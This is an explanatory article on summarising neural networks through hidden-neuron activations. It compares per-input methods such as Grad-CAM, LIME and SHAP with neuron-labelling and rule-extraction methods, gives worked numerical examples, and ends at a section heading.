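# Explaining neural networks with model-level summaries of hidden-neuron activations

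## What a neuron-based summary of a model is, and how it differs from explaining one prediction

A model-level summary of a neural network is a short account of what the network has learned and where it succeeds or fails. Researchers build one by running the network on many inputs, recording how the units inside it respond, and condensing the record. This is a form of interpretability, the part of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most interpretability methods explain a single output, such as why a classifier mistook the dog in one photograph for a wolf.

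The network is made of units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The layers of neurons between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, but nobody chooses what each hidden neuron should respond to. Only some end up responding to things a person can name, such as fur or wheels.

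The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer before the output. In a typical image classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so any difference between a boat and a truck that affects the scores must be present in those activations. This makes the layer a natural place to start. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) analyzes classifier errors using features from this layer.

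Image networks often apply the same unit at every position of the picture, which produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) count the unit behind each map as one neuron. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has a separate activation at each token.

### Explaining one prediction

The oldest of the common per-input methods for images is the gradient heatmap. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from an easy case. If the score of the class "boat" were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the weights themselves would show which pixels matter. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates the class score $S_c$:

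$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is a derivative that measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. The heatmap colours each pixel by the size of its derivative. The approximation holds only near $I_0$, and $w$ is different for a different image.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Call $A^k$ the activation map of neuron $k$ in the last convolutional layer, $Z$ the number of positions in the map, and $y^c$ the score of class $c$. Then

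$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The first formula averages the derivatives over the map to get one weight per neuron, which measures how much the class score rises when that neuron's activations rise. The second multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, and sets negative totals, which count against the class, to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in some of the networks tested, that is stretched to cover the image. Grad-CAM uses hidden activations, but it is still a per-input method because it computes both the maps and the weights anew for each image.

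LIME ignores the inside of the network. To explain a prediction, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They run the model on every copy, give the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fit a simple linear model to the outputs. Fitting means minimising

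$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ the simple model, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the list of words or patches still present in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the original input $x$. A cap on the number of words or patches in $g$ keeps the explanation readable. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation, and they hold for the neighbourhood of that one input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature which matters locally may not matter globally, and the reverse.

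SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of the input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\Big]$$

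Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $f_S(x_S)$ is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the features one at a time.

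Suppose a sentiment model reads the review "not good", and its positive score is 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.9 with "good" alone and 0.1 with both. If "not" is added first, it contributes −0.1 and "good" then contributes −0.3. If "good" is added first, it contributes +0.4 and "not" then contributes −0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". SHAP values always add up to the output minus the starting value, which here is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Calculating them exactly requires every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people estimate them. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, still name SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted methods for explaining a trained model after the fact.

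### Summarising a whole model

A per-input explanation takes a model and one input. SHAP also needs background data to estimate the expected output when some features are unknown. A model-level summary takes a model and a dataset, and it can change when either changes. For example, a summary of a boat detector over holiday photographs may not hold for the same detector over satellite images. Building a model-level summary takes up to four steps.

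The first is to record a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on input $i$. *ActiVis* (2017), an interactive tool developed with researchers and engineers at Facebook, displays this table more or less unchanged and lets users merge the rows for a group of inputs.

The second step reduces the table, which can be large. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.2 million training images, so a penultimate layer of 2,048 neurons produces about 2.5 billion activations. Hohman and colleagues keep only the most strongly activated neurons for each image, then count how many images in each class each neuron was kept for. This reduces a class of a thousand images to one row of counts. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool for extracting rules from networks, can replace each activation with "on" or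 "off". Singla and colleagues rank the neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the model errs, and keep the top twenty.

In the third step, a person or program describes each remaining neuron in terms a reader can understand, such as "water" instead of "column 1456". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a neuron as a function from inputs to activations, and a description as an approximation of that function that a person can understand. A good description has to account for both the inputs that activate the neuron strongly and the inputs that do not. Inspecting the ten images with the highest activations checks the description only against the first kind.

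The last step relates the neurons to outcomes. One adds a column to the table that records whether the model was right on each input, and looks for groups of inputs in which errors pile up. Singla and colleagues measure such a group $C$ with two fractions:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{inputs in } C}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{all errors}}$$

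The group's error rate is compared with the base error rate, which is the error rate over the whole dataset. Choosing a group with a higher error rate tends to reduce the fraction of all errors that the group covers. A group of one misclassified image has an error rate of 100% but covers almost none of the errors, while the whole dataset covers every error but has only the base error rate. A useful failure mode has a reasonably high error rate and covers a reasonably large fraction of the errors.

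Many studies skip a step. A system that only has to warn of an error before it happens can predict outcomes directly from activations, without describing any neuron. A map of what a network has learned may not include errors.

### Two things that look similar

Pooled per-input explanations are the easiest to mistake for a neuron-based summary. Ribeiro and colleagues extended LIME to create SP-LIME, which builds a table with one row per input and one column per word or patch, fills it with LIME weights, and picks a few inputs that together cover the most important columns. SHAP software draws bar charts of importance over a whole dataset. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews SpRAy, which clusters large numbers of heatmaps to find recurring strategies, including reliance on spurious cues. All three go beyond a single prediction, but they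 combine finished explanations, each about the parts of one input, and inherit any faults in them. Producing enough explanations can also take a long time. In 2016, LIME needed about ten minutes for one image on Google's Inception network, so a thousand images would have taken nearly a week.

People also generalise informally from a few explanations, and the result can be badly wrong. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested an example in *ExSum*. In a correctly classified film review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48, which suggests that strongly positive words push the output strongly upward. They turned this into a rule (words more positive than "memorable" have SHAP values between 0.48 and 1) and checked it over the corpus. The rule applied to 1.6% of the words and held for 3.1% of those. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which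 rules out very little. The 3.1% is not a general estimate, because it comes from one sentiment classifier and a rule chosen to illustrate the danger. But stating a pattern exactly and counting how often it holds is a generally useful check, and it is just as necessary for summaries of activations.

The other related approach learns global rules from a model's inputs and outputs. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, trained networks to predict which recipes a person would prefer. They then queried each network as an oracle and used a logic-learning program to find a compact set of rules that reproduced its choices. The rules describe the whole model without referring to its neurons. This is an advantage when a company gives access only to a model's outputs, but two networks with identical outputs get the same rules, however different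 their hidden layers are.

One borderline case is *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which explains networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a payment network. It uses hidden activations to find a few representative nodes, then has a language model write rules about the visible properties of those nodes and their neighbours. The activations determine which nodes get a rule but do not appear in the rules.

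### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier gets two of eight photographs of boats wrong. One neuron in its penultimate layer has the description "water" and counts as active when its activation is above 0.5.

| Photograph | "Water" neuron | Active? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yacht at sea | 0.9 | yes | boat (correct) |
| 2. Ferry in a harbour | 0.8 | yes | boat (correct) |
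| 3. Canoe on a lake | 0.8 | yes | boat (correct) |
| 4. Rowing boat on a river | 0.7 | yes | boat (correct) |
| 5. Barge in a canal | 0.6 | yes | boat (correct) |
| 6. Dinghy on a lawn | 0.1 | no | boat (correct) |
| 7. Motorboat on a trailer | 0.0 | no | truck (wrong) |
| 8. Hull in a workshop | 0.0 | no | aircraft (wrong) |

The model makes errors on two of the eight photographs, a base error rate of 25%. Both errors are among the three photographs on which the neuron is inactive, so this group has an error rate of 67% and an error coverage of 100%. The model makes no errors on the five on which the neuron is active. The summary is that this model tends to miss boats that are out of the water.

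A heatmap of photograph 7 alone might colour the wheels of the trailer for the answer "truck", and that could be an accurate account of the output. It would show nothing about water, because there is no water in the picture. LIME and SHAP have the same limit, because they divide the credit among the parts of an input that are present. A patch of tarmac that counts against "boat" might lead a reader to suspect that the surroundings matter, but the reader would have to look at other photographs to find out. The pattern is a difference between two rates, 67% and 0%, which can only be measured over several inputs.

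The table does not show that the water neuron's inactivity causes the errors. Boats on land may also stand on trailers, lie under covers or show the underside of the hull, and any of these differences could cause the errors while the neuron's inactivity merely correlates with them. The match could also be due to chance. If two errors fell at random among the eight photographs, both would land in the inactive three in 3 cases out of 28, or about 11% of the time. That is weak evidence for a neuron chosen in advance, and almost none for the best of 2,048, because a couple of hundred neurons that are equally often inactive but unrelated to the errors could match them as well by luck. Testing the neuron on more, new photographs would settle whether the match is due to chance.

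They would not show whether the neuron causes the answer. Testing that requires an intervention, such as setting the water neuron to 0.8 for photograph 7, leaving the rest of the layer as it is, and recomputing the output. If the answer changes to "boat", the neuron's activation affects the answer for that image. Wan and colleagues therefore treat association and intervention as different levels of evidence. In some summaries the neuron cannot be the cause, because it belongs to a different network from the one whose errors are being studied. Singla and colleagues often read the activations from a second network trained to withstand small changes to its input, because the neurons of such a network are easier to interpret. In that case they treat the features as properties of the images and claim only that these correlate with failures.

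The two kinds of explanation therefore serve different decisions. A doctor wants to know why the model predicted flu for a particular patient, and a list of the symptoms that counted for and against flu answers that question. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and headache count for flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. An error rate over ten thousand other patients would not explain that prediction. An engineer deciding whether to release the model, or which training images to add, needs to know what the model relies on in general and where it fails. Hohman and colleagues complain that single-image explanations "can easily miss a bigger picture" and become tedious to inspect beyond a handful. But a few such explanations can reveal a shortcut that appears in nearly every image, such as the snow behind the wolves in an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.

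### Neurons with several meanings, and sparse autoencoders

The boat example assumed that the "water" neuron responds only to water. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as water and blue car paint. When such a neuron is active, the image doesn't necessarily contain water, and the images on which it is inactive no longer form a group with a simple description.

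The best-known explanation for such neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in very small artificial networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "is written in French". They model a layer's activations as a vector $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. A layer of 100 neurons can have at most 100 directions at right angles to each other. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up traces of others.

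The overlap does little harm when few features are present at once. In the smallest case, a single number stores two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where both strengths are zero or positive. If the two rarely occur together, a positive $h$ almost always means the first feature is present and a negative $h$ the second, so a ReLU can separate them. Shi and colleagues report that this recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, and that those in the first layers of language models are often extreme cases. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, neurons also look polysemantic when the feature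 directions do not overlap but are rotated away from the neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get the separate features back. It is a second, smaller network that somebody trains on the recorded activations of the first, without any labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models (2023)* was one of the papers that brought the method to language models. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ of a layer into a longer list of numbers $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

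$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

Each entry of $z$ is a sparse autoencoder feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the layer. The penalty makes $z$ sparse by pushing most entries to zero, so the decoder has to rebuild each activation vector from a few active features. The constant $\lambda$ controls how sparse $z$ is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that without the first term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that do not preserve the original activation. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$ for each input.

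Sparse autoencoders usually have more units in the middle than at the ends, unlike ordinary autoencoders, which compress their input into fewer units. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, uses 512 units for a layer of 128 neurons so that features that share neurons can have separate units.

Once the sparse autoencoder is trained, a researcher can rebuild the table of activations with one column per feature instead of one per neuron, then describe the columns and relate them to errors as before. The columns are often easier to name, though researchers disagree about how far to trust the names. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against reading an inactive feature as absent information, since a more specialised feature sometimes activates in place of a general one. In the boat example,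 a "harbour" feature might be active on photograph 2 and the "water" feature at zero, even though the photograph shows a ferry on water.

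## How activations are turned into descriptions of what a model has learned

A column of activations is a list of numbers, which has to be described in words for a summary. Researchers used to write these descriptions by looking at the images that activated a neuron most strongly and guessing what those images had in common. But a layer can have hundreds of neurons, and two people may guess differently, so from 2017 onward several groups automated the work. Most of their methods predate 2025, though newer systems still build on them. The studies are mainly demonstrations, in which researchers build a summary of a network and show what it contains.

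### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each neuron as a detector for one visual concept and measured how well it detected that concept. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and bedrooms. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

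The method runs the network on every image and records the activation map of each neuron $k$. It then sets a threshold for that neuron, high enough that only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps exceed it. After enlarging each map to the size of the labels, it marks the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$, the area of image $x$ where the neuron is strongly active. If $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union:

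$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose the neuron's mask covers 60 pixels of one image and 40 of another. The label "water" covers 150 and 50 pixels of the same images, and the mask and label overlap on 50 and 20. The intersections total 70 pixels. The unions are 60 + 150 − 50 = 160 and 40 + 50 − 20 = 70, which total 230, so the IoU is 70/230, or about 0.30. A perfect match would score 1. The method compares the neuron with every concept and keeps the concept with the highest score.

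Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it looks because the activation threshold limits the mask to about 0.5% of the pixels, which makes high scores hard to reach. If water covers 5% of the pixels, for example, a neuron whose mask always falls on water can score at most 0.5/5 = 0.10. The cut-off is a convention, and Bau and colleagues found that moving it changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

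They also asked people to judge the labels for AlexNet, an early image network, trained here to recognise scenes. The raters saw 15 images per neuron with the most active patches highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages exclude neurons that people could not name either, because they cover only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a human label (194 of 256 in the last convolutional layer). Some automatic labels were close but wrong, such as "crosswalk" for a neuron that a person had labelled "horizontal lines". The method can only choose from the concepts in Broden, so a neuron that responds to anything else gets a poor score or a misleading name.

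Counting the different concepts a layer detects gives a rough summary of it. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the early layers, while objects and their parts appeared mostly in the last. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, because its input contained no colour.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether single neurons are worth naming. They replaced the 256 neurons of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The rotated layer held the same information but had 80% fewer distinct detectors. The network's own neurons therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. Other directions, such as sparse autoencoder features, could still match concepts better than the neurons do.

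### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection labeled one neuron in a scene classifier "bullring", but longer descriptions showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) produced such descriptions by searching for logical formulas over the labels. The search starts with the single labels that have the highest IoU, joins each to other labels with AND, OR or NOT, scores the new formulas, keeps the best ten and repeats. For one neuron, "water" had an IoU of 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16.

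For neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the mean IoU of the best description rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of this increase is automatic, because a search that allows ten labels can still choose a formula with one. The formulas are still far from perfect descriptions, and a list of ten labels can be hard to read, but they help distinguish neurons that respond to a shared feature from those that respond to unrelated things. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three objects with vertical rails, a feature Broden has no label for. Another's was "operating room OR castle OR bathroom", which have no obvious common element. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic and the other 69% meaningful, though deciding whether a list has a common element is partly subjective.

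They applied the same search to a language model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The labels were simple facts about the sentences, such as whether one of them contains a certain word. Many neurons matched crude rules. For example, one was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and its activity made the model more likely to answer "contradiction".

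Mu and Andreas then measured how accurate each model was on the inputs that activated each neuron. Accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas in the scene classifier (a correlation of 0.31), but lower in the language model (−0.60). A rule about single words is too simple for the language model's task, so a neuron that such a rule describes well probably tracks a spurious feature.

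Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to find ways to fool the models. The neuron for water that is not blue contributed to the class "swimming hole", and when they made the water in a picture blue, several networks classified it as "grotto". In the language model's example, the first sentence of a pair described three women preparing a meal. They changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", so the correct answer became "neither", but the model predicted "contradiction". These edits show that researchers can use a description to predict a mistake. But the cases were hand-picked, and an edit to the input changes the activations of many neurons at once, so they do not prove that the named neuron caused the mistake.

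### Choosing labels with a reasoner

Labeling thousands of images takes less work if people list the objects in each one instead of outlining them. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) uses such lists with a method called Concept Induction. The method takes a set of positive examples $P$, a set of negative examples $N$ and background knowledge, and looks for a description that fits the positives and excludes the negatives. The background knowledge was a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia.

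The network was a ResNet50V2 that sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and the neurons were the 64 in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, Dalal and colleagues found the highest activation over 1,370 images. Images that reached at least 80% of this maximum became the positive examples, and images at or below 20% became the negative ones. They linked the objects in each image to classes in the hierarchy. A reasoner, which is a program that draws logical conclusions from stated facts, then looked for the class or combination of classes with the highest coverage:

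$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : E \text{ fits } p\}| + |\{n \in N : E \text{ does not fit } n\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

The reasoner labeled neuron 1 "crosswalk". It used no pixel data and did not run the network, so someone who doubts a label can trace the logical steps that led to it.

To test the labels, Dalal and colleagues used each one as a search term on Google Images and ran the network on the new pictures. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images it retrieved (its target images) activated the neuron. Coverage was a poor guide to whether a label would pass. Fourteen neurons were inactive on every image. The other 50 all received labels with a coverage above 0.96, but only 20 of those labels passed. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of its 87 new images activated the neuron. With 10 positive examples and 990 negative ones, a description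 that fits no image still has a coverage of 99%, because it is right about all the negative examples.

The extended account, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, lists the activation rates on target images and on non-target images, which are the pictures retrieved for all the other labels. A selection shows how much the neurons differ:

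| Label | Target images that activate the neuron | Non-target images that activate it | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace, coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% | yes |
| Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | yes |
| Shower stall, screen door | 98.5% | 31.7% | yes |
| Skyscraper (neuron 22) | 99.4% | 54.9% | yes |
| Road (neuron 48) | 100.0% | 73.9% | yes |
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | yes |
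| Fire hydrant | 5.7% | 13.2% | no |

One caption defines "activate" as exceeding 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the activation values fit only a threshold at or near zero. In a second test, for example, neuron 22 counted as active on 56% of non-target images, although its median activation on them was 0.33. Its mean activation on pictures of skyscrapers was 3.97.

The rule for confirming a label doesn't use the non-target column, and 13 of the 20 confirmed neurons were active on more than half of the non-target images. Even the crosswalk neuron is a weak sign of a crosswalk. If one image in twenty shows a crosswalk, about 4.4% of all images will show one and activate the neuron (0.887 × 5%), while about 27.5% will activate it without showing one (0.289 × 95%). Only about one activation in seven would then come from an image with a crosswalk. Many of the false alarms were other road scenes,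 so "road markings and the like" might be a better description. The crosswalk images that didn't activate the neuron were mostly computer-generated, whereas the network was trained on photographs.

Dalal and colleagues compared activation strength on held-out images. For every confirmed label except "building" (19 of 20), target images activated the neuron significantly more strongly than non-target images did. This is good evidence that the labels are related to what the neurons respond to, but a neuron can easily pass this test and still respond to many other things.

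They also tried two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to choose from 20,000 common English words, produced 8 confirmed labels. GPT-4, given the lists of objects in the positive and negative images, produced 27. Many of GPT-4's labels were broad, such as "Street Scene" and "Bathroom", and close to the categories the network was trained to output. The reasoner's labels were confirmed for fewer neurons than GPT-4's but were more varied, with 19 different labels against 14. Dalal and colleagues report a separate experiment in which people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than the reasoner's, and labels written by people better than both.

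In December 2025, Das, Dalal and Hitzler extended the approach to text in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*. They trained a network to sort news stories into world, sports, business and technology, and split the stories into positive and negative examples for each of 64 hidden neurons. They then picked words that were typical of the positive stories and uncommon in the negative ones, and looked up the matching nouns in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. These steps replaced the reasoner and the Wikipedia hierarchy. GPT-4 then wrote test sentences with and without each concept.

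Of the 53 neurons that could be tested, 31 passed the 80% mark on the first batch of sentences. On a second batch, 25 of those 31 passed again, and 23 of the 25 showed a significant difference between target and non-target sentences. A neuron labelled "software, code, internet" was active on 90% of its target sentences and 20% of the others. The non-target rates were generally much lower than for images, between 10% and 40% in the second batch. But each batch had only ten target and ten non-target sentences per neuron, so one sentence changes a rate by ten percentage points. The labels also stay very close to the four news categories. Several neurons share the label "iraq, gaza strip, baghdad", which may mean little more than "world news". The test sentences also came from a language model instead of a newspaper.

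### Drawing a class as a graph

A list of labelled neurons doesn't show how the neurons combine to recognise something. Summit, the tool by Hohman and colleagues, addresses this for one class at a time. It counts how often each neuron is among the most active for images of the class, and does a similar count for the connections between layers. In a convolutional network, a neuron's activation map is built from a sum of contributions, one from each neuron in the previous layer. Summit measures the influence of each contribution by its largest value, records the five most influential neurons for each image, and counts how often each connection appears.

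The result is a graph with neurons as points and influences as lines between them. A variant of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, picks out the neurons that are often active for the class and well connected to other important neurons. Summit shows each of these neurons as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, alongside ten real image patches that do the same.

Hohman and colleagues used Summit to examine InceptionV1, which classifies the tench, a yellow-brown fish, accurately. Contrary to their expectations, the early layers of the tench graph had many features for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Detectors for fish and scales first appeared in a middle layer and responded only to the fish's body, not its eyes, face or fins. A later feature seemed to combine people and fish, as "hands holding fish". The researchers then found that most of the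 training photographs showed a person holding up a catch. For comparison, they drew the graph of the lionfish, which has venomous spines and is rarely held by people. That graph had no people detectors, few fish parts, and many stripes and quills.

Hohman and colleagues conclude that the tench class depends on features of people. This is very plausible, and the lionfish graph shows that people neurons do not appear for every fish. But nearly all the tench photographs contain hands, so neurons for hands would be active on them even if the final score ignored those neurons. The researchers also measured influence from one layer to the next, not on the score for "tench". They did not remove the hands from a photograph, switch off the people neurons, or check how often the network missed a tench in the water. High activity alone can also be misleading. They found five neurons that responded to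 irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image, whatever the class, and had to remove them and redraw all the graphs.

### Grouping inputs by the activity of a whole layer

*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) groups inputs that a layer treats alike, using all the layer's neurons. For a convolutional layer, the method first reduces each activation map to one or two numbers, such as its average, so that a dog on the left of the picture and a dog on the right look the same. It then divides each neuron's values by the largest absolute value that neuron reaches, so that neurons with a wide range don't dominate. A clustering algorithm finds groups of inputs with similar activations, and a person works out what the members of each group share. One group showed people holding fish, which had also appeared in a different network.

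In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, one group consisted of images of people holding fish. Some groups in the output layer for fish classes also contained only fish in people's hands. After checking the tench photographs, Bäuerle and colleagues suspected, as Hohman and colleagues had, that the network might have learned the setting instead of the fish. The two studies used different methods and networks, but both networks were trained on ImageNet. Their agreement is therefore partly due to the photographs, since almost any sensible way of grouping them would put anglers together.

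This method needs no list of concepts and can find patterns that nobody thought to label. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer already separated straight lines from lines tilted to the left or right. One group of images that a CIFAR-10 classifier labeled as dogs included a bird and a horse, which points to a mistake worth investigating. The names given to the groups are less reliable, because people can agree on what a set of images shows and still miss what the network responds to. Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on names for a selection of the groups. The groups also depend on the inputs used, and Bäuerle and colleagues say the method cannot list everything a model has learned or measure its quality.

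### Finding rules between groups of neurons

In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) looked for neurons that are active together across layers. Their algorithm, ExplaiNN, turns each activation into "on" or "off", using zero as the threshold for ReLU networks. It then searches for rules $X \rightarrow Y$, where $X$ is a group of neurons in one layer, $Y$ is a group in the layer before it, and the neurons in $Y$ are usually on when those in $X$ are. The search starts at the output, where $X$ is a group of classes, and works backwards.

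The number of possible rules is enormous, and older programs for finding them often return millions. ExplaiNN chooses among them with the minimum description length principle, under which the best set of rules $M$ is the one that minimizes the total length of the rules and the table of activations $D$ written using them.

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \big[L(M) + L(D \mid M)\big]$$

Here $L$ is a length in bits. Suppose neurons A and B are both on for the same four of eight images. There are 70 ways to choose four images from eight, so stating which four takes $\log_2 70 \approx 6.1$ bits for each neuron, or 12.3 in all. With the rule A → B, stating the images for A also gives those for B. This saves about 6.1 bits, so the rule is worth keeping if it takes fewer bits than that to write down. A real pattern over thousands of images saves far more, but most coincidences save fewer bits than their rule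 takes to write down. Because real activations are noisy, a rule may also apply when some of its neurons are off.

In VGG-S, a network trained on ImageNet, one rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. Fischer and colleagues generated a picture that activates all five neurons, and it showed the characteristic face of these breeds. Pictures generated for each neuron alone showed little recognisable, so labelling the neurons separately would have missed the pattern. Other rules separated the neurons shared by huskies and malamutes from those linked to only one of the two. Rules can also be chained through several layers. One chain for a set of dog breeds led to features for dogs seen from the side, which Fischer and colleagues took as a sign that the network had adapted too closely to the poses in its training photographs.

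They also changed the network, which most demonstrations don't do. For each class, they set to zero the weights leading to it from the neurons that the rules had linked to it. Accuracy on the class fell to zero in most cases, and dropped much more than when they zeroed the same number of random weights leading to that class. The linked neurons clearly matter for the answer. However, random weights are a weak comparison, because many of them probably come from neurons that are off for the class, and zeroing those changes nothing. Zeroing the largest weights, or those from the most active neurons, would have shown how much the rules add to a simple ranking.

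Fischer and colleagues obtained from a few hundred to 3,000 rules per run, so someone still has to choose which ones to read. Computing the rules took up to six hours for ImageNet.

### What the methods need, and what has followed

The methods differ in the unit they describe and in what they need besides the network and a set of inputs.

| Method | Unit described | What else it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
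| Network Dissection | one neuron | images with labelled regions | one label |
| Compositional Explanations | one neuron | labelled regions, or word features for text | a logical formula |
| Concept Induction | one neuron | lists of objects, a concept hierarchy, new images for testing | one or two class names |
| CLIP-Dissect | one neuron | a second model and a list of words | one word |
| ExplaiNN | groups of neurons in two layers | a way to picture what a group responds to | a set of rules |
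| Neural Activation Patterns | a whole layer | a person to name the groups | groups of similar inputs |
| Summit | a class, across layers | class labels and pictures of what each neuron responds to | a graph |

Concept labels make a method's output easier to interpret but limit what it can find. The Broden dataset had no label for vertical rails, for example, and a list of objects cannot describe a tilted line. Methods without concept labels avoid this limit, but a person then has to interpret pictures, which again involves guessing. Describing neurons one at a time suits a network in which each neuron represents one concept, but it can miss a concept spread over several neurons, such as a dog's face represented by five.

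Since these studies, researchers have increasingly replaced hand-made labels with large pretrained models, as in the recent methods SemanticLens, DEXTER and LINE for image models. A pretrained model can supply a much wider vocabulary, but it can also give a neuron a fluent but wrong name. Researchers have also continued to work on logical rules, with methods such as NeuroLogic, from *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025). In language models, they now often describe sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

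## Testing whether neuron descriptions are accurate

A summary repeats any mistakes in the neuron descriptions it includes. Researchers usually check a description by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and seeing whether the description fits them. This is quick, but several studies since 2023 have shown that it misses much of what neurons do.

### Scoring a description

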